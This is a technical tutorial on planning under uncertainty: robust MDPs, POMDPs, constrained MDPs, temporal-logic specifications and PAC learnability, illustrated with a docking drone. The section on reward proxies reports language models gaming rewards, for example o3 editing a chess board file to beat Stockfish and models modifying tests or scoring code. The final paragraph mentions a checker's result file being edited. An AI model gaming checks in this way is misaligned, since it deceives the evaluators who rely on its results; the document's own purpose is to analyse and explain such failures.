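With exact probabilities there is no need for an opponent, and the Bellman equation applies. Value iteration approximates its solution, and a *linear program* gives the solution exactly. A linear program minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. Here the unknowns are the values of the states:

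$$\text{minimise } \sum_s V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \;\text{ for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Minimising is compatible with the agent's goal of getting as much reward as possible, because the inequalities require each state's value to be at least what its best action is worth, and minimising removes any excess.

The drone's program has three inequalities. The narrow route requires $V_{\text{depot}} \ge 89.0$, the wide route requires $V_{\text{depot}} \ge -5 + V_{\text{mid}}$, and attempting to dock requires $V_{\text{mid}} \ge 84.8 + 0.09\,V_{\text{mid}}$. The smallest values that satisfy all three are 93.2 for the midpoint and 89.0 for the depot. At the depot, the inequality for the narrow route holds with equality, so "narrow" is the optimal action.

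In practice, people more often use value iteration or policy iteration (Suilen and Pérez, 2026, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*). Policy iteration evaluates one policy exactly, switches each state to the action that looks best under the resulting values, and stops when no switch improves the policy. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the computation most algorithms need grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so planning gets harder as the agent gives more weight to distant rewards. Value iteration needs about 690 sweeps to guarantee a thousandfold reduction in its error at $\gamma = 0.99$, and about 69,000 at $\gamma = 0.9999$.

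An exact model can't represent uncertainty about its numbers. The planner's output therefore doesn't show that forty test flights are too few to distinguish a crash rate of 5% from one of 5.7%, the rate at which the wide route becomes better.

### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

In a robust MDP, each state and action has a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over next states, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst case:

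$$V(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

The reward is now inside the sum because a step's expected reward also depends on the probabilities. Suilen and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which the agent picks an action and an imaginary opponent picks the probabilities. This opponent is weaker than the one that could crash the drone at will, because it can only choose probabilities within limits, and chance still decides the outcome.

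Suppose the engineers know only that an attempt from the midpoint crashes with probability between 0.005 and 0.03 and leaves the drone at the midpoint with probability between 0.05 and 0.15. (A later section covers how to obtain such intervals from data.) Otherwise the drone docks, so the docking probability lies between 0.82 and 0.945. This is an interval MDP, and the planner can find the worst distribution without a search. It sorts the outcomes from worst to best and gives each its lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability in that order, raising each outcome to its upper bound before moving to the next.

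| Outcome of an attempt | Worth to the drone | Lower bound | Upper bound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | −25 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Midpoint again | about 85 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Docked | 95 | 0.82 | 0.945 | 0.82 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.875, which leaves 0.125 to assign. The planner adds 0.025 to crashing and 0.1 to staying at the midpoint, so docking stays at its lower bound. In a larger model the planner sorts the outcomes again in every sweep of value iteration, because their order can change as the value estimates change.

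In the worst case, the chance $x$ of eventually crashing from the midpoint satisfies $x = 0.03 + 0.15x$, so $x = 0.03/0.85$, or about 3.5%. In the best case it is $0.005/0.95$, or about 0.5%. The wide route meets a limit of 2% under the exact model, but may or may not meet it under the interval model, so the engineers have to fly more tests or accept the uncertainty.

The intervals also affect the choice of route. The wide route's worst-case return is 84.9, down from 88.2. If the narrow route's crash rate were exactly 5%, it would still be better, with a return of 89.0. But the forty test flights don't rule out a crash rate of 12%, which would lower its return to 80.6. A robust planner therefore chooses the wide route. Such a planner can reject an option merely because there is less data on it. Replacing the minimum in the equation with a maximum gives an optimistic planner, which has the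 opposite bias.

### Rectangularity and excess caution

The max-min equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is valid only if choosing the worst distribution for one state-action pair does not restrict the choice for any other, an assumption called *(s,a)-rectangularity*. It has this name because the set of allowed probabilities is a product of smaller sets, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

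Real uncertainties often break the assumption because they share a cause. Suppose a drone flies out and back on a day when the wind blows steadily from either the east or the west. The outbound leg has a crash risk of 3% in an east wind and 1% in a west wind, and these figures are reversed for the return leg. The round trip therefore has a risk of about 4.0% in either wind. A rectangular model takes the worst wind for each leg separately, so it gives a risk of $1 - 0.97^2$, or about 5.9%. If the limit were 5%, the planner would reject the flight even though it meets the limit in either wind.

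Dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, can't easily avoid this error. It stores one number for each state, the value of everything that follows. At the turning point, it calculates that number for the worst return leg and doesn't record which wind made the outbound leg bad. The modeller can add the wind to the state, but this increases the number of states.

*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that if rewards may depend on the next state, as the drone's do, dynamic programming works in general only for *s-rectangular* sets, a slightly larger class that includes the (s,a)-rectangular sets. Researchers had proposed other kinds of set to reduce excess caution. The main alternative works if rewards don't depend on the next state, but the paper shows that its worst case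 equals that of the smallest rectangular set around it, so the planner is just as cautious with either set.

An s-rectangular set allows dependence between actions in the same state. For example, suppose a drone can land on either of two pads, and a vent blows across both. The pads' crash risks add up to 10%, but the split is unknown. If the drone always uses the same pad, its worst-case risk is 10%. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, its risk is 5% whatever the split, provided the split doesn't depend on the result of the toss. The best robust policy may therefore have to randomise, although this makes the drone harder to predict. Grand-Clément adds a practical objection from medicine, where it is awkward to explain to practitioners that a random number generator helps choose a treatment.

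A drone that keeps returning to the midpoint might face the same unknown probabilities each time or different ones. Suilen and colleagues report that this difference does not affect the worst-case value for (s,a)-rectangular sets and memoryless policies.

How much computation planning takes depends on which dependencies the model allows. The table covers convex sets and discounted reward. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though doing so may take exponential time.

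| Unknown probabilities may depend on each other | Sufficient kind of policy | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: (s,a)-rectangular | Memoryless and deterministic | In NP, and polynomial if the discount factor is fixed |
| Within one state: s-rectangular | Memoryless, possibly random | In PSPACE |
| Anywhere | May need the whole history and randomness | NP-hard even to evaluate a given policy |

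Suilen and Pérez proved the upper limits in the first two rows for sets described by linear inequalities, the form that most practical tools use. Their proof for the first row shows that a linear program can compute the worst case of any fixed policy. A planner can then alternate between evaluating and improving the policy, as in ordinary policy iteration.

### What the algorithms of November 2026 change

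The ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that it performs more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits. In a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, the number of operations depends only on how many variables and inequalities there are. In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* still listed the existence of such an algorithm for all linear programs as an open question, but OpenAI released one on 24 November.

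Exact MDP planning is a linear program with one variable per state and one inequality per state and action, so a planner can now find an exactly optimal policy in strongly polynomial time. This means that the number of operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and inequalities, however many digits the probabilities have and however close $\gamma$ is to 1. Policy iteration already achieved this for a fixed discount factor, but it doesn't in general. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) cites a proof from the same year that policy iteration is not strongly polynomial even for deterministic MDPs.

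For robust MDPs with (s,a)-rectangular sets and a fixed discount factor, Suilen and Pérez noted that their version of policy iteration would be strongly polynomial if the linear programs inside it could be solved in strongly polynomial time, which is now possible. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) offers a more direct route for such models. It writes the whole robust problem as a single linear program of polynomial size, even though the obvious formulation isn't convex.

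The link between robust planning and parity games is no longer a reason to think that robust planning is hard when the discount factor is part of the input. Suilen and Pérez had argued that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also solve parity games. In October, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (2026) reduced the time needed to solve a wide class of stochastic games to quasipolynomial, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player stochastic games with perfect information among the November results. Parity games reduce to such games, so they can be solved in polynomial time too.

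The same holds for (s,a)-rectangular robust MDPs if the model lists the corner points of each set, because such a model is a stochastic game. Listing the corners of an interval set is easy when an action has three possible outcomes, as at the drone's midpoint. But the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, so listing them may take too long when there are many.

These advances matter more for theory than for the engineers' next flight, because the bound is polynomial in the number of states, and a model with 40 yes-or-no features has about a trillion states.

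### When the agent cannot see the state

Robust planning has another limitation when the wind is steady. A drone that struggled on its way out could infer which wind was blowing and wait before flying back, but a memoryless policy does not use this evidence. If the engineers can list the possible winds, they can write one MDP for each. Suilen and colleagues explain that such a set of MDPs is a special case of a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the hidden part of the state is which MDP the agent is in.

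An agent in a POMDP receives observations that depend on the state without fully revealing it. It can summarise everything it has seen and done in a *belief* $b$, which gives a probability to each state. Suppose it takes action $a$ and then observes $o$. Before the observation, the probability of being in $s'$ is $\sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$, the average over the states it might have come from. Bayes' rule multiplies this by $O(o \mid s')$, the chance of seeing $o$ in state $s'$, and rescales so that the results add up to 1:

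$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'') \sum_s P(s'' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}$$

Suppose the air at the dock is either calm or gusty. An attempt crashes with probability 0.005 in calm air and 0.03 in gusty air. If the air is gusty 20% of the time, the average crash probability is 0.01, as before. From one step to the next, calm air turns gusty with probability 0.1 and gusty air turns calm with probability 0.4. A sensor reports gusts with probability 0.8 in gusty air and 0.1 in calm air.

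The drone starts with a belief of 0.2 that the air is gusty. After one step the prediction is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, so the belief is unchanged. Then the sensor reports gusts. The two products are $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ for gusty air and $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ for calm air, so the new belief is $0.16/0.24$, or 67%. An attempt now has a crash risk of 2.2%. If the drone waits a step, the prediction falls to 43%, and a report of calm air lowers it to 15%. An attempt then has a crash risk of 0.9%.

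Whether to wait depends on the objective. Calm air is worth at most about 4 points more than gusty air, and waiting loses 5, so a planner that maximises reward attempts the docking at once, while one that has to keep the risk of each attempt below 2% waits. An MDP without the hidden weather couldn't represent this choice, because every attempt would carry the same risk.

The update depends on correct error rates for the sensor. If ice jams the sensor so that it always reports calm air, the drone's belief in gusts settles at about 3%, however hard the wind blows. The update also never assigns probability to a state that the model omits, which is part of the problem of open-ended settings.

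### Planning with beliefs

A POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, but there are infinitely many beliefs, so a planner can't keep a table of them. Over a finite horizon, it could instead compare every conditional plan, such as "attempt now; if pushed back and the sensor reports gusts, wait". But with only two actions and two observations, there are about 2.1 billion plans five steps long.

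*Point-based* planning, which Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced in 2003, relies on how a fixed plan's expected return varies with the belief. The plan has one expected return if the air is calm and another if it is gusty, so its return at any belief is a weighted average of the two. Each plan's return is therefore a straight line when plotted against the belief, and the best possible value at a belief is the height of the highest line there. The planner picks a few hundred or thousand beliefs that the agent is likely to reach and keeps the best plan it can find for each, rather than finding every line that is highest somewhere. At every other belief it uses whichever of these plans has the highest expected return. Its value estimate is never too high, because the agent could really follow each plan, but it may be poor far from the chosen beliefs, for instance after a rare run of sensor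 errors.

*Monte Carlo tree search* plans only for the agent's present situation. The planner draws a state at random from the belief, simulates a run from it and records the return. Over thousands of runs it builds a tree whose branches are actions and observations. At a point in the tree with history $h$, it picks the action with the highest score

$$\hat Q(h,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$

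where $\hat Q(h,a)$ is the average return of action $a$ so far, $N(h)$ counts the runs through $h$, and $N(h,a)$ counts those that took $a$ there. The average favours actions that have done well, the square root favours actions that few runs have tried, and $c$ sets the balance. A simple default policy finishes any run that leaves the tree. The agent then takes the best action, receives a real observation, updates its belief and searches again. Silver and Veness published this form of the method for POMDPs in 2010. It needs only a simulator, and the cost of a run doesn't depend on how many states the model has.

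The program Ataraxos plans from sampled states to play Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's 40 pieces. It uses a neural network to estimate what the hidden pieces are, samples likely arrangements and simulates the consequences of candidate moves. According to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), it won 15 of 20 games against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, drew 4 and lost 1.

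Strong play on average does not guarantee safety, however, because sampling can miss rare disasters. If an action leads to disaster once in 10,000 times, a thousand simulated runs of it have about a 90% chance of missing the disaster. The search converges on the best action as the number of runs grows without limit, but a drone in flight has perhaps a second to choose.

Better algorithms can't remove all of this difficulty. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold. Their proof uses POMDPs whose observations carry no information, so a plan is just a string of actions. Finding out whether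 such a policy exists then amounts to deciding whether a probabilistic automaton, a machine that accepts each string with some probability, accepts any string with a probability above the threshold. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide this for every probabilistic automaton.

Some planning problems can still be solved, at least approximately, despite this result. If later rewards count for less, a planner can come as close to the optimum as required by looking far enough ahead and ignoring the steps beyond. A drone whose battery lasts forty steps already has a finite horizon. Certainty is also easier to check than a 98% chance of success. Suilen and colleagues note that an algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches the goal with probability exactly 1, though in the worst case it needs exponential time.

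## Stating what the agent must do: rewards, constraints and temporal logic

Value iteration, robust planning and tree search all require someone to specify the objective first, and its form affects what anyone can predict about the agent. A reward function scores every step. A constraint limits an expected quantity, such as the chance of a crash. A formula in temporal logic describes which sequences of events are acceptable.

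### Rewards that miss the point

A reward is usually a proxy, a number that is easy to measure and normally rises when the agent does what its designers want. Suppose the engineers want the drone to prefer the wide route, so they add 10 points for every step that ends at the midpoint. A drone that waits there gains 10 points and loses the usual 5, for a net 5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever is worth $5/(1-0.99) = 500$ points, while docking gives 95 once. The optimal policy is therefore to fly to the midpoint and hover. The bonus matched the engineers' intention on the flights they had in mind, but a planner that correctly maximises reward will choose any flight that scores higher, including one they didn't intend.

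*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for programming agents, defines *reward hacking* as optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. Palisade Research documented a case when it told language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they couldn't beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. In one run it edited the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. The models had an instruction in words instead of a numerical reward, but the problem is the same, because the board file determined who was winning and was easier to change than Stockfish was to beat.

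Numerical scores can lead to the same behaviour. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores on programming tasks by modifying the tests or the scoring code, or by finding the answer the scorer used to check their work. The evaluators had first tested these tasks on people and other agents to make them resistant to cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds that agents sometimes cheat even when explicitly told not to.

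The problem may be shrinking. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported in December that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A lower rate is welcome, but it covers only the tasks in the test and the hacks that the testers noticed. (A later section deals with cheating that spreads through groups of agents.)

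### A limit on expected cost

A *constrained MDP* lets the engineers state a limit on crashes directly, instead of guessing whether the crash penalty should be above or below 41. It adds to an ordinary MDP one or more cost functions $C_k$, each with a limit $d_k$, and the task becomes

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \text{ for every } k$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_{C_k}$ the expected total of cost $k$. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the drone's expected cost is its crash probability.

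The usual way to learn such a policy is the *Lagrangian method*, which *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies to the design of agents' behaviour. It combines the reward and the constraints into one function:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big( J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k \big), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

With the multipliers $\lambda_k$ fixed, this is an ordinary reward problem with an extra penalty on each cost, so any RL algorithm can work on it. The method alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers, raising $\lambda_k$ while the policy exceeds limit $k$ and lowering it while the policy stays below it.

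Suppose the limit on crashes is 3%. With $\lambda = 0$ the drone takes the narrow route and crashes too often, so $\lambda$ rises. At about 21 the two routes become equally good. Together with the original penalty of 20, that makes the familiar 41. But on either side of this value the best policy is a fixed route, with a crash rate of 5% or 1.1%, and the drone can do better than always taking the wide route. It can toss a biased coin and take the narrow route with probability $q$, where

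$$0.05\,q + 0.011\,(1-q) = 0.03$$

This gives $q \approx 0.49$ and an expected return of 88.6, against 88.2 for the wide route alone.

The coin toss is typical of constrained problems. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites the general theorem that, with a single constraint, some optimal policy is a random mixture of two deterministic policies, each optimal for a different multiplier. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) explains that, with more constraints, an optimal policy needs no more randomised actions than there are constraints. A planner that knows the probabilities can find such a policy by linear programming.

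The constraint has made single flights harder to predict. The entropy of a flight is now 1.43 bits, compared with 0.29 on the narrow route and 0.57 on the wide one. Once the coin has been tossed, the flight's crash risk is either 5% or 1.1%, not 3%. A drone that tossed the coin once and then always flew the same route would also meet the limit in expectation, but 49% of such drones would have a 5% crash risk on every flight.

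Two policies avoid this with little loss in score. Always taking the wide route lowers the score by only 0.4 points per flight. A timetable that sends 48 of every 100 flights along the narrow route keeps the average crash rate just under 3% without randomness, so a neighbour with a copy can tell which way the next flight will go. Each flight on the narrow route still carries a 5% risk, however. If the limit exists to protect the people under that route, it should apply to each route separately.

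On this problem, Lagrangian training makes the policy switch repeatedly between the two routes. While the drone uses the narrow route, it exceeds the limit by 2 percentage points, and the multiplier rises in proportion to that excess. While it uses the wide route, it stays 1.9 points below the limit, and the multiplier falls in proportion to that margin. The policy therefore spends about 49% of the updates on the narrow route, which gives the correct mixture only as an average over training. Engineers who stop training and keep the latest policy get a single fixed route, possibly the narrow one, which breaks the limit.

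### Requirements about sequences of events

Requirements about order, such as "don't dock before passing the midpoint", are awkward to express as rewards or expected costs. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking programs, was designed for them. An LTL formula combines simple statements about the present state, such as "docked", using "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$), "not" ($\neg$) and four temporal operators. $\mathsf{X}\,a$ means that $a$ holds at the next step, $\mathsf{F}\,a$ that it holds eventually, and $\mathsf{G}\,a$ that it always holds. $a\,\mathsf{U}\,b$ means that $b$ eventually holds and that $a$ holds until then.

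An LTL formula is either true or false of a given run, so the usual task is to maximise the probability that it is true. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) includes the probability in the formula itself. The last two rows of this table are in PCTL.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The drone never crashes | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{crashed}$ |
| It does not dock before reaching the midpoint | $\neg\text{docked}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{midpoint}$ |
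| It returns to the depot again and again | $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{depot}$ |
| The chance that it ever crashes is at most 2% | $\mathsf{P}_{\le 0.02}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{crashed}]$ |
| It has at least a 98% chance of docking within three steps | $\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.98}[\mathsf{F}^{\le 3}\,\text{docked}]$ |

On the wide route the drone crashes with probability 1.1% and docks within three steps with probability 98.1%, so both PCTL formulas hold. On the narrow route the figures are 5% and 95%, and both fail. (The next section explains how to compute such probabilities for larger models.)

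A policy that satisfies $\mathsf{P}_{\le 0.02}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{crashed}]$ crashes with probability at most 0.02. Optimality for a reward does not guarantee such a limit. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a formula also lets somebody else check whether a learned policy satisfies it. A precise requirement can still be incomplete. A drone that never leaves the ground satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{crashed}$, so the engineers should require it to eventually dock and never crash, written $\mathsf{F}\,\text{docked} \land \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{crashed}$.

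### From a formula to a reward

RL algorithms need rewards. Alur and colleagues describe the standard recipe for getting them from a formula, which begins by translating it into an *automaton*, a small machine that reads the run step by step and remembers only what matters to the requirement. For "eventually dock and never crash" it needs three states:

- *Flying* is the initial state. Docking moves the automaton to *done*, and a crash moves it to *failed*.
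- *Done* means that the drone has docked and has not crashed. A later crash still moves the automaton to *failed*.
- *Failed* is permanent.

A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton reaches *done* and stays there.

The second step is to form the *product* of the automaton and the MDP, whose states are pairs of a drone state and an automaton state. Each time the drone moves, the automaton's state is updated to reflect what happened. Here the drone can reach only four pairs: (depot, flying), (midpoint, flying), (docked, done) and (crashed, failed). There are no more pairs than the original four states because the drone's state already shows whether it has docked or crashed.

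The product is needed when the right action depends on the past. Suppose the drone has to photograph the midpoint, return to the depot and stay there. At the depot, it must leave if it hasn't taken the photograph and stay if it has, which no deterministic memoryless policy in the original MDP can do. The product splits the depot into two states, one for before the photograph and one for after, so a memoryless policy in the product can choose a different action in each. An RL agent can use the product without knowing the transition probabilities, because it can take a step in the environment and then update the automaton.

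The third step attaches rewards to the automaton's moves, which turns it into a *reward machine*. Here the reward can be 1 for every step spent in *done* and 0 otherwise. Over an endless run, the average reward is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average equals the probability of success. That probability is 95% for the narrow route and 98.9% for the wide one, so an agent that maximises the expected average takes the wide route.

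Most RL algorithms, however, maximise a discounted sum, so later success counts for less. If rewards are scaled so that docking on the first step is worth 1, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the narrow route is worth 0.95 and the wide one 0.978, so they are still ranked correctly. Suppose gusts now push the drone back on 90% of its attempts, with docking still 90 times as likely as crashing. The wide route still ends in docking 98.9% of the time, but it takes about eleven steps, and its discounted value drops to 0.90. The agent therefore switches to the narrow route, which crashes more often.

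A higher discount factor would correct this case but fail in stronger wind. Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward machine solves the problem in general. For some sets of states and actions, any choice of rewards and discount factor will fail under some transition probabilities, because the policy with the highest expected discounted reward won't be the one most likely to reach the goal. The designer can't rule out these cases because the transition probabilities are unknown. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the practical consequence, which is that the optimality proofs for several LTL algorithms depend on parameter settings that are hard to determine, and a poor setting can produce a suboptimal policy.

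Average rewards work better. They suffice for "eventually" and "always", as in the drone's machine, but Alur and colleagues showed that no single machine that reads only the labels can handle "again and again" in every environment. They left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proved that it can, for every LTL formula, if the machine has memory. The same paper gives an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy, but only in the limit, so the engineers still don't know after how many test flights they can stop.

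### What finite data cannot settle

A PAC guarantee would bound the number of samples needed. The user picks a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

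*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that such a guarantee is possible only for formulas decidable within a finite horizon. For each of these formulas, there is a number $H$ such that the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Dock within forty steps" is such a formula, but "eventually dock" and "never crash" are not, because a run that hasn't yet docked or crashed may still do so.

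For example, a drone hovers in front of two hatches in one of two environments. In the first, each try at the left hatch docks the drone with probability $p$, each try at the right hatch crashes it with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. In the second, the hatches are swapped. The best policy in each environment keeps trying the docking hatch and eventually docks with probability 1.

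Any try that docks the drone in one environment would crash it in the other. Every policy's chances of docking in the two environments therefore add up to 1, and no policy can be within $\epsilon$ of the best in both if $\epsilon$ is below one half. The algorithm has to find out which environment it is in. But with probability $(1-p)^N$, nothing at all happens in $N$ tries, and then the data are the same in both. The algorithm can only guess, and in at least one of the environments it guesses wrong at least half the time. Its failure probability there is at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$, and keeping this below $\delta$ requires

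$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, that means 230 tries if $p$ is one in a hundred and 2.3 million if it is one in a million. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of tries is enough. The same pair of environments rules out a PAC guarantee for "never crash", a result that Alur and colleagues reached independently. Yang and colleagues show how to build such a pair for every formula whose truth cannot be decided within any fixed finite horizon. They also ran existing algorithms on the two-action problem with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

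With a finite horizon, the rare event has little effect on a policy's chance of success. If the battery lasts forty steps and $p$ is one in a million, even the best policy docks on only 0.004% of flights, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of docking by at most 0.004 percentage points. But over a million such flights, a drone that had guessed wrong would crash about forty times. The guarantee is therefore of little use unless the horizon covers the whole period of operation, and a longer horizon needs more data.

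Already having the policy doesn't help. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, asked whether samples can confirm that a given policy reaches its goal with probability 1. The natural evidence is a *ranking supermartingale*, a function that gives every state a non-negative number which falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the agent reaches the goal. To show that every flight ends, one can use the expected number of remaining steps, which is 2.1 at the depot, 1.1 at the midpoint and 0 at the end. Anyone who knows the probabilities can easily check this. But if the only transition towards the goal is rare enough, no sample of a size fixed in advance can reliably distinguish an agent that will get there from one that is stuck. Akshay and colleagues proved that samples alone are therefore insufficient to find such a function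 or to check a supplied one.

### Ways round the theorem

One solution is to change the objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is *uniformly continuous*, meaning that for every $\epsilon$ there is a horizon $H$ such that any two runs with the same first $H$ steps have scores within $\epsilon$ of each other. If a procedure can also compute the score to any accuracy, the objective is learnable with finite computation as well as finite data. "Eventually dock" is not uniformly continuous because two runs can match for any number of steps and still score 0 and 1. Discounting makes it uniformly continuous. If docking at step $t$ is worth $0.99^t$, nothing after step 459 can change the score by more than 0.01. The result covers discounted reward machines and a discounted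 version of LTL, whose learnability had been unknown.

The guarantee then applies to the discounted objective, which can differ considerably from the original. In the strong wind described above, an agent could learn a policy with a PAC guarantee of near-optimality for the discounted objective and still take the route on which it crashes more often. Discounting makes sense if late success is worth less, but the resulting guarantee does not show that the agent's probability of crashing is close to the lowest possible.

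The alternative is to keep the formula and give the algorithm one more fact about the environment. The most common choice is a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on every nonzero transition probability. This excludes the arbitrarily rare event on which the impossibility proofs rely, and it lets Akshay and colleagues learn a valid ranking supermartingale from samples. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) instead uses the *$\epsilon$-recurrence time* $T$. Within $T$ steps, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, a run has entered a group of states that it can never leave and visited every state in it twice, which makes its long-term behaviour visible.

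Their algorithm treats every action that it hasn't yet tried often enough as if it guaranteed success. The best policy in this optimistic model therefore tries those actions, and the optimism disappears as the data come in. The number of samples needed is polynomial in $T$, $1/\epsilon$ and the numbers of states and actions, but can still be large. In a test with 12 states and four actions, the formula from the proof requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state. The simulation took 40 minutes, and the algorithm always found an optimal policy. Perez and colleagues suspect that far fewer samples would be enough.

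Knowing $T$ is more useful than knowing $p_{\min}$. For the drone, $T$ is about four steps at $\epsilon = 0.05$. If the engineers know only that $p_{\min} = 0.01$, the general formula for converting $p_{\min}$ gives an upper limit on $T$ of about three billion steps.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, replace the extra fact with a guess. In stage $k$ their algorithm assumes that $p_{\min}$ is at least $1/2^k$ and sets both the tolerance and the failure probability to $1/2^k$. Eventually the guess is low enough and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. From then on, each stage returns an optimal policy unless its sampling fails, and with probability 1 sampling fails in only finitely many stages. For the drone this begins at stage 7, where the guess of 1/128 is below 0.01 and the tolerance is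 well below the gap of 0.039 between the routes. But that calculation uses the true probabilities. Engineers who don't have them can't tell whether stage 7 is late enough, so they don't know when to stop.

How useful these results are depends on the source of the extra fact, which is a lower bound on the probability of every possible event. In a randomised protocol or a game with dice, the designer chose the probabilities and knows the smallest. For a drone in real weather, the bound is an assumption about the very events nobody has seen, and test flights can't confirm it.

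### Repairing specifications and catching wrong ones

An agent may also fail because a formula is correct but too coarse to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a system that rewrites such formulas automatically. It works on tasks of the form "reach this region while avoiding that one", joined by "then" and "or", and represents them as a graph with regions as nodes and tasks as edges. When the agent's success rate on an edge stays below a threshold, AutoSpec looks at sample runs and tries up to four repairs in order. The first trims the target region to the part that successful runs reached and marks as unsafe the places where runs failed. The second inserts a waypoint halfway, the third restricts the starting region to places from which runs succeeded, and the fourth sends the agent through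 a different region.

In a nine-room maze whose goal region included a trap, trimming the goal region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In randomly generated mazes with 100 rooms, the same learning algorithm succeeded about 60% of the time with AutoSpec and 20% without it. A second learning algorithm spread its exploration thinly over all the edges, and some edges had no successful runs. This left AutoSpec without the data it needed, and it reported failure.

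Ambadkar and colleagues proved that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. A repair therefore cannot weaken the user's requirement, but the original requirement may itself be wrong. For example, the label "docked" might come from a contact sensor that also triggers when the drone bounces off the dock. If bouncing is easier than docking, most of the "successful" runs will be bounces, and AutoSpec will refine the task towards them. Temporal logic has its own proxy problem, because each basic statement in a formula depends on some measurement. A chess agent can still satisfy "eventually win" without winning, by editing the file from which the checker reads the result.

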